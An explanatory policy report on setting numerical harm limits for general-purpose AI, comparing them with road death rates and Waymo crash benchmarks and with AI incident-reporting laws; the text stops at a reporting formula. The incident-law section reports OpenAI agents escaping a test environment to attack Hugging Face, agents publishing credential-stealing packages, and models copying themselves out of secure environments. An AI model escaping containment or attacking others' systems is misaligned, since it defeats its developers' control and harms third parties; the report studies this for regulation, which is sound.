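# Measurable harm targets a government could set for general-purpose AI

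## What a harm target is and how to judge one

A harm target is a numerical limit that a government sets on a harm, or on a proxy for it, and checks over a stated period. Limits on tailpipe emissions and on pesticide residue in food work this way. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear energy, food, medicine and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, while firms have to show that they stay within it.

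No such number exists for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for almost any task. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate, even for the categories of AI it treats as high-risk. Almost all current AI standards cover how a company builds and manages a system rather than how often the system fails. Part of the difficulty is practical, because before a government can cap a harm, it has to decide what counts as one, what amount of use to measure it against, and who is responsible when the number is too high.

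### The parts of a harm target

An imaginary rule for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, has all the parts:

> Each calendar year, the company that runs a companion chatbot must keep hospital admissions for self-harm that the chatbot encouraged to no more than 2 per million user-years.

A user-year is one person using the product for a year, or two people using it for six months each. A company with 50 million user-years could have 100 such admissions and still comply.

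The imaginary rule counts hospital admissions for self-harm that the chatbot encouraged, and small changes to that wording would change the total a great deal. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Under that definition, a family's unproven allegation and a conversation that nearly led to harm would both count. The imaginary rule excludes both, as well as people who hurt themselves but never went to hospital.

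Exposure is the amount of use against which the harm is counted, here user-years. Suppose a chatbot has 30 admissions over 10 million user-years, and the next year 45 admissions over 30 million. The rate falls from 3 per million to 1.5, so the company moves from breach into compliance even though 15 more people went to hospital. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates a similar pattern in its case study of conversational AI and self-harm, where total harm is rising but use is rising much faster, so harm per use is falling. It suggests that limits on deployment or access may suit a harm that grows mainly because use grows, while a harm that becomes more frequent per use calls for work on its mechanism. It adds that a full analysis would also subtract any harm the AI prevents by displacing other causes. For the chatbot, that means crediting the people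 it talked out of self-harm, whom hospitals don't record.

A government has to choose the ceiling (2 per million) and the period (one year) together, because small counts vary a lot by chance. Take a chatbot with 1 million user-years and a true rate of 4 admissions per million, double the ceiling. If admissions are independent, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and the chatbot will pass, with two or fewer admissions, in about 24% of years. With 50 million user-years, the same chatbot would average 200 admissions against an allowance of 100 and would practically never pass. Counting over several years would make the test more reliable for chatbots with few users, but a dangerous product would stay on sale for longer.

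The last part is the party responsible for a breach. Under the rule, this is the company that runs the chatbot, which may not have built the underlying model.

### Four things a rule can bind

A harm target constrains an outcome. Most AI rules so far constrain something earlier: the computing power used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, or the process a company follows.

Training compute is the easiest of these to check. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on where to set such thresholds. The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, which favours compute, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Some also thought compute thresholds were easy to game. A compute limit can cover a harmless climate model but miss a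 small model that produces a lot of misinformation.

Tested capability is more closely tied to the danger. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, and a regulator can apply it before anyone gets hurt. But it measures what people could do with a model, not how often they do it. A process rule is even further from the harm, because it governs the company's conduct without requiring a particular result.

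Scholars of regulation have older names for two of these choices. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Cary Coglianese describes performance-based regulation as a rule that sets the outcome and leaves the firm to work out how to reach it. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) defines management-based regulation as a rule that requires the firm to plan by identifying its hazards, writing procedures to control them, and monitoring whether the procedures work. Food processors in the United States work under a rule of this kind. Each plant must find the points in its production line where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point, and keep records that inspectors can read.

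A harm target is a form of performance-based regulation, whose main weakness is that it can be no better than the regulator's ability to observe the outcome. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because onboard computers apparently detected the laboratory equipment. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the pollution that the legal limits implied. Regulators found out only after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

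Cheating is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it is used as a target. European fuel-economy ratings are a more ordinary case. The ratings come from laboratory tests, and before 2007 no European policy depended directly on them. EU standards and national taxes then began to reward cars that burned less fuel in those tests. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* treats what followed as gaming in the spirit of Goodhart's law. In its data on more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years, described in a companion Cato brief, the gap between the laboratory rating and the fuel burned on the road rose sharply when the policy changed.

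Bad measures can also do damage when nobody is trying to game them. Early American airbags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, so they deployed with the force needed to do that. That force killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents.

### The case for plans, and the reply

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI suits management-based rules better than fixed limits. Their argument has roughly these steps:

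1. AI systems differ enormously in their uses, their internal design and their training, and the harms differ with them. A car that hits a pedestrian and a hiring tool that marks down women have little in common.
2. The systems and their uses keep changing, often fast.
3. Regulators write rules by generalising, which works when the regulated things are fairly stable and the causes of their problems are fairly well understood.
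4. Fixing the outcome instead of the design does not get round this, because the outputs that matter are often too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor.
5. Firms know more about their own systems than a regulator can.

So the law should require each firm to look for risks, act on them, check the results and revise, and outside auditors should verify that it does. Some evidence supports this approach. Coglianese and Crum cite research linking American states' pollution-planning laws to lower toxic emissions, and food-safety planning rules to fewer illnesses.

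The case against harm targets depends mostly on the claim about monitoring, which is also the claim most open to exceptions. Coglianese and Lazer's general framework recommends management-based rules where both firms are too varied for a standard technology and the government cannot cheaply measure outcomes or a good proxy for them. Where it can measure them, a performance standard remains an option however varied the firms are. They also note that the analysis can apply to one component of a problem. So even if AI's harms as a whole cannot be monitored, a particular harm might be. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow for this. They accept that an AI braking system could still have to pass the test for brakes, and that a law could require a chatbot to respond in a specified way, such as with details of a crisis line, when a user asks how to commit self-harm.

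The usual objection to relying on plans is that nobody can judge a plan adequate without a stated level of acceptable harm. A company might report that it has tested its chatbot, trained its staff and set up a hotline, and the regulator would still have to decide whether that was enough. Coglianese and Lazer observed in 2003 that neither firm nor inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure is. They also explained why a firm might exploit this uncertainty. When safety costs a firm money, the firm carries out its plan only if the expected penalty for leaving it on paper is greater than the net cost of carrying it out. Compliance then depends on whether the regulator can recognise and punish a poor plan or one that isn't carried out. American food inspectors often could not. Three years after the planning rule reached fish processors, most of them still had plans that broke it, and inspectors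 in meat plants could check whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good.

European law has the same problem with AI. The draft AI Act asked providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this test unworkable. The final text requires the risk left after safeguards, called residual risk, to be acceptable, but gives no number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that criteria for acceptable risk should be set before the assessment begins, and warns about shifting baselines. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, total risk can rise without any single increase looking alarming.

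Once someone states a level, the strength of the safeguards becomes a calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides the acceptable harm by the harm expected if the public had open access to a model:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \frac{H_{\text{benchmark}}}{E[H_{\text{AI,public}}]}$$

The result, s_max, is the largest share of that open exposure that safeguards may let through. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the central estimate of expected harm is $67.9 billion. Safeguards may then let through about 1.5% of the exposure if the benchmark is $1 billion, or about 0.7% if it is $500 million. The harm estimate is very uncertain, and the paper puts the realistic range for s_max between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. Even so, a company would know what its plan for screening customers and blocking misuse had to achieve, and an auditor would know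 what evidence to ask for.

The reply does not quite prove that the standard must be a ceiling. Britain's nuclear regulator mainly asks whether a further cut in risk would cost far more than it was worth, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the AI Act in a similar way. This is also a standard, but it requires an expert regulator who can judge each case and knows what the next safeguard would cost. A government can also combine plans with numerical limits. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to have a plan and also tests their products against limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark similarly propose regulatory markets, in which government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies oversee the firms.

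### Why generality makes it harder

Unlike a meat plant, which makes only food, a general-purpose model writes children's stories, drafts contracts, checks code and gives advice on medicines, and each use can go wrong differently. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that these uses share no objective that rules could target. They share only technical features, such as model size or training compute, which are poor guides to harm. A general-purpose model is also harder to test than a tool that screens job applicants, because it lacks that tool's defined task, bounded set of inputs and known right answers. Its behaviour also changes with the instructions and extra training that other companies add.

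AI use also has no common unit. A mile driven means roughly the same thing for two cars, but a "conversation" with an AI system may be one question about spelling, a nightly talk that runs for months, or an agent working alone on a company's software for a day. If a government capped the rate of harm per conversation across all of a model's uses, the developer could lower that rate by attracting millions of harmless spelling questions.

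Many companies may also stand between the model and the person harmed. One trains it, another hosts it, a third adapts it with further training, and a fourth sells the app. American product liability has a doctrine for component suppliers, but it assumes that a court can still tell the component from the finished product. Further training alters the model, so Wang and colleagues expect courts to struggle to separate one company's contribution from another's. They do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, because developers are few and keep control over the systems they release.

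They mainly recommend regulating uses and consequences, and using technical stand-ins only in narrow circumstances. For harm targets, this suggests setting separate numbers for particular harms in particular settings, as in the chatbot rule, rather than one number for "AI".

### Four tests

Any candidate has to pass four tests.

A target must be measurable, meaning that someone outside the company can count the harm and the exposure well enough to tell a breach from bad luck. The chatbot rule does poorly on this test for small companies, for the statistical reason above. Measuring it also requires hospitals to ask patients about chatbots and the company to open its usage records.

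A harm target must also resist gaming, so the easiest way to lower the number should also lower the harm. A chatbot company might improve its figures by counting dormant accounts as users, but this would protect nobody. It might also improve them by having its product end the conversation whenever someone mentions self-harm, which could leave a person in danger with no one to talk to.

Attribution depends on how much of the harm would have happened without the company's system. People harmed themselves before chatbots existed, and a transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged self-harm without showing that the encouragement caused it. A similar problem arose in food safety in 2001, when a US appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its authority with its *Salmonella* limits for meat processors, because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat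 when it arrived.

The fourth test is whether the same number indicates the same level of danger in different deployments. A companion app that attracts lonely and distressed people may record more self-harm than a homework helper even if it does its users more good. A single ceiling for both would penalize the companion app for the people it attracts, unless the regulator adjusted for how much self-harm to expect among them without it.

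## Crash and death rates per mile driven

The road death rate is the number of people who die in traffic crashes divided by the total distance driven. In the United States, the usual unit is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The latest official rate is 1.02, for the first half of 2026, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released on November 10, 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths in those six months, 2.5% fewer than in the first half of 2025, although people drove 0.8% more. For the whole of 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10, down from 1.19 in 2024.

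### Where the two numbers come from

The death counts come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a national record that NHTSA has compiled since 1975 from police reports, death certificates and other state records. The mileage comes from the Federal Highway Administration, which estimates it from traffic counters on the roads. Carmakers supply neither number, so they have little chance to distort the rate. State records take months to complete, so the most recent figures are projections.

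A death rate depends on which deaths it includes. For the same six months, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12, about 10% above the official one. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, counts deaths up to a year after a crash and includes crashes in driveways and car parks. NHTSA counts deaths within 30 days of crashes on public roads.

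Dividing by miles matters most when travel changes suddenly. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove 11% less than in 2019, but deaths rose by 7%, according to *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report from the transportation research group TRIP. Deaths per 100 million miles rose by 21%, from 1.11 to 1.34, so the death count alone understated how much more dangerous driving had become. Over the longer term, deaths were 3% higher in 2025 than in 2015, but the rate was 4% lower.

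The American rate is mainly a statistic. No law caps it, and no driver or carmaker breaks the law when it rises. It is also a loose policy goal, because federal highway law requires each state to set its own yearly targets for the rate and for the numbers of deaths and serious injuries. A state that misses too many targets without improving must write a plan and reserve some federal money for safety projects.

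### The rate applied to a machine

Self-driving cars turn a national statistic into a possible test for one product. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest set of figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

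| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these differences, and all three are statistically significant. The first row is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is exact, a Poisson interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of 85% to 99%.

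The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end crashes fell much less, to 88 from an expected 169, perhaps because careful driving can't always prevent a car from being hit from behind.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the roughly 32% that are never reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles, used the same basic approach.

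The newest independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The researchers started with 1,692 crash records that self-driving companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate touching a car, which left 736. They read the account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 met or might have met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

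Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles by this measure, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgement about police reporting is subjective, but it can be checked against the original records, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the team coded as reportable and 16% of those it coded as not reportable.

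### Disputes about the human benchmark

The most common complaint, made in Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that average human driving is a low bar. Human crash rates include people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating those rates does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace the driving people do now. It would also like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

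The average for human drivers also includes people in old cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about Tesla, which reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with its supervised driving system on, compared with about 0.23 million for the benchmark. Many cars in that benchmark have no modern safety technology, and a human supervises the Tesla. The age of the cars seems to matter little for Waymo. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of recent models.

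Injury rates are also harder to compare because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This must account for part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much.

Careful researchers can produce very different benchmarks, which is the larger problem for a regulator. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, which multiplies its figure by about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts that its taxis serve, while the IIHS used the whole urbanized area. Waymo's crash rate is 90% below the human benchmark by its own method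 and about 76% below by the IIHS method. But a legal ceiling at the human average would be about five times stricter under the IIHS method than under Waymo's.

The definition of a crash can matter even more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used company and regulatory data to compare self-driving cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Its rates range from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, depending on the group. The IIHS counts only crashes in police records, and its rate for the city's human drivers is 2.4 per million miles.

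Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly like the average human would look 1.7 times as dangerous.

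### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a legal safety benchmark based on human drivers. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles and take it into account when judging whether a car is safe. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those cars.

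The Act sets no numerical target for either aim. Any figures would have to come from the statement or the guidance around it, and the Department for Transport called for evidence on the statement in 2025. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorized cars perform on the road and to publish yearly reports, which provides a way to check whether the cars meet any target that is set.

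A crash rate suits the second aim much better than the first. A car that is slightly safer than the average driver could make Britain's roads safer and still fall short of a careful and competent driver. To calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, the government would need to know both their crashes and their miles, but it faces the same gap in the data that Waymo describes.

The death rate depends heavily on whether it includes drunk drivers. In the United States in 2013, it was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and alcohol played a part in about 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the rate for everyone else was roughly 0.64.

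### How many miles would prove it

A new car has no record, so a regulator needs to know how much driving without a death would be enough. The rule of three gives a quick answer. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

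$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below a ceiling, a company therefore needs an event-free record whose length, in miles or user-years, is 3 divided by the ceiling. The imaginary chatbot rule has a ceiling of 2 hospital admissions per million user-years, so a company would need 1.5 million user-years without an admission.

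In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for cars at RAND, an American research organization. They used the 2013 death rate:

$$n=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance increases with a safer benchmark. It is 294 million miles at the latest American rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, and about 470 million at the rough rate without drunk drivers.

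These distances assume that nobody dies. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. They concluded that companies cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a company's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

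In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that is too few miles to show that their fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. The rule of three puts the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 6 per 100 million miles, while the rate for human-driven vehicles in the same areas was about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with the human-driven rate would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

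Waymo has since driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately, and it groups deaths with serious injuries. Aviation's limits on failures per flight hour are far lower, so testing them this way is even less feasible.

RAND's calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety that defends RAND's conclusion. Waymo changes its software often, and its results pool every version. Splitting them by version would leave too few miles to judge each one. Pooling is reasonable if updates mostly make the cars safer, but the good record of earlier versions could mask a dangerous new one for a while.

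### How the measure can mislead

American regulators require self-driving companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo volunteers its mileage, so its crash rate depends on the company's own figure. Its competitors release little or no mileage data, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. The IIHS team found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which has since stopped running driverless cars, and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage these counts don't show which company was safer.

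*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the gap by comparing the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports. A lower share of intersection crashes suggests that a company handles intersections well relative to the rest of its driving. But a company could also lower that share by having more crashes elsewhere, so the method cannot replace a crash rate per mile.

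Combining incident counts with mileage from a different source does not help much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents from a public database by miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. However, the incidents came from several places, not just California, and included near misses. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero.

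Changes to reporting rules can also lower crash counts without any improvement in driving. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the minimum damage at which a minor crash must be reported, which brought company reports closer to police records but could also sharply reduce the number of reported crashes.

Companies can also lower their rates by driving where crashes are rare. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow roads, although the researchers lacked the mileage for each type of road needed to confirm it. Weighting the benchmark by district, as Waymo does, removes some of the advantage but does not adjust for time of day, because official mileage is available only as a yearly average.

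California's disengagement counts are an older and worse measure. For years the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over for safety. Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so they seemed a convenient proxy, but the count depends on the driver's judgement and on which takeovers the company considered necessary. A company could improve its figure by testing on empty roads. It could also tell drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous.

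The resulting rankings meant little. For 2019, Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu ranked higher, with roughly 18,000 miles per disengagement to Waymo's 13,000, but with only 6 events the difference could easily be due to chance. The measure is also unavailable once a company removes the safety driver, which is when the public most needs a way to judge safety.

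Airbags make a better proxy. They fire in serious collisions, and a company gains nothing by persuading its staff to record fewer of them.

### What general-purpose AI has and lacks

The death rate works because of several features that driving happens to have:

| Feature | Driving | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders record the harm | Police and medical records capture nearly every death | Mostly lacking: these records rarely show whether someone had used an AI system |
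| One unit of exposure | A mile | Lacking across uses, though user-years may work for a single product |
| Enough exposure to detect the harm | Plentiful for injuries, slow to build up for deaths | Present for popular products, though not for very rare disasters |
| A baseline without the machine | Human drivers in the same area | Available for some narrow tasks, and missing for most uses |
| A visible link to the harm | The car is at the scene and its sensors record the crash | Partial: companies hold logs, but the harm may come later and somewhere else |
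| A stable system | Doubtful even for Waymo, which pools software versions | Weak: companies replace models often, and customers adapt them |

AI's clearest advantage is scale. A popular chatbot can build up in weeks the exposure that a taxi fleet needs years to collect, and the company already has the usage records. The missing baseline is harder to fix, and it matters because a baseline makes it possible to compare crash rates without ruling on fault. Waymo's figures include every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it, and so does the human benchmark. A government could likewise count every hospital admission for self-harm among a companion chatbot's users, regardless of what the chatbot said. It would then need the admission rate among similar people who don't use the chatbot.

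A government can get usage data more easily, because it can require companies to report it. If AI incident reporting collected harms without usage, it would repeat the mistake American regulators made with self-driving cars, when they collected crash reports without miles driven.

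## Yearly counts of serious AI incidents

The simplest harm target for general-purpose AI would be a limit on how many serious incidents a company may have in a year. An incident counts as serious if it meets a reporting rule's definition, and it can be either a harmful event or a failure that could have caused serious harm. A government could adjust for usage by dividing the count by the number of sessions. Getting the count right is harder, because it depends on what the law treats as an incident and on how hard each company looks for incidents.

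### What the reporting laws count

The European Union and California already require some AI developers to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of them limits the number. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares their definitions, which differ mainly in how much harm has to happen first:

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
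| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest ones | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
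| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours |

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. The deadline for cybersecurity breaches is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

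Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the final reporting deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that discovers an incident six months after it happens still has up to 15 days to report it, and incidents the company never discovers go unreported.

Article 73 also applies to few systems at the moment. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and an amending law has postponed the main rules for them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. So for the next year, any European count will consist mostly of reports about general-purpose models.

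### A definition written for systems and applied to models

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which are models set up for some use. Its original draft covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out, but they did not write a new definition of a serious incident for models. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents (2025) covers high-risk systems but not the separate reporting duty for models.

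LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a break-in from July 2026 that was not a "serious incident" on a literal reading of the Act. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, meaning AI models working on their own with software tools, were involved, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and there is no public sign of a serious rights violation. The remaining criterion is "serious harm to property", and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects.

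The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches to try to close the gap, but neither is binding. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could cover only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that the phrase also covers attacks by a model, because one of the Commission's examples is a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

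It is also unclear which models the duty covers. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part and went on sale during the incident, which gave a firmer legal basis for reporting.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A European count of these three events could therefore be one, two or three, depending on how a company's lawyers read the Act.

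California's count would probably be lower still. Three of the four incident categories in SB 53 require physical harm or a catastrophe (at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The fourth requires the developer to judge whether a model's deception materially raised catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that the law will often not cover an agent that escapes its test environment and commits a cyberattack. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and public information does not show whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold.

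A state executive order has called for a wider definition. LawAI recommends listing observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not harm follows. Such a list would suit a harm target much better, since two inspectors with the same logs should usually agree whether a listed event took place. But the wider definition would raise the count in its first year even if AI had become safer, so the government would have to reset the limit each time it changed the definition.

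A limit also needs a rule for when to count one event as several incidents, a problem that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unresolved. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. A company close to its limit would naturally count it as one. Counting each outside organisation whose systems an agent entered would be harder to manipulate, but it would treat a trivial intrusion the same as a disastrous one.

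### What the public databases count

Official totals are scarce. California will publish only an annual aggregate, and SB 53 does not require the first one until 2027, so there is no official figure for 2026 yet. European reports go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

The public totals come instead from databases that now list thousands of incidents, taken largely from news stories. The two main ones are the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, which filters them and uses a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's monitor searches the web for news articles and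 classifies them automatically.

The monitor's total is only loosely related to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers break-ins at two companies, Hugging Face and Modal, in one entry, with an AI-generated explanation based on the wording of a press article. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records a company's warning, which the monitor labelled a hazard because no harm had occurred. The labels are sensible, but a total that combines incidents and hazards rises when companies issue more warnings.

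Press-based counts also measure media attention. Journalists are more likely to cover a sudden, dramatic event than a slow or widespread harm, and both databases rely heavily on reports in English. If newspapers covered AI twice as much, the count could double with no change in the technology.

One entry in an incident database can represent one person or thousands. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they represent rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the later figure must come from three entries that each cover many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase therefore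 reflects what organisations chose to publish in 2025.

These databases are still useful for finding unexpected kinds of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework* also uses their counts as a lower limit, because the true number of harms cannot be below the number on record. But to set a ceiling, a government needs something close to the true number, which the databases cannot supply.

### The reporting paradox

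Companies have much better information about their own systems than journalists do, so a government would probably base its limit on company reports. Such a limit can penalize companies for better monitoring. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents per billion sessions. The first detects 20% of them and reports 20. The second monitors more carefully, detects 80% and reports 80. The second company would look four times as dangerous and would exceed a limit of 50 per billion, while the first would meet it.

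The reported rate R is the true rate T multiplied by the share detected, d:

$$R = d \times T$$

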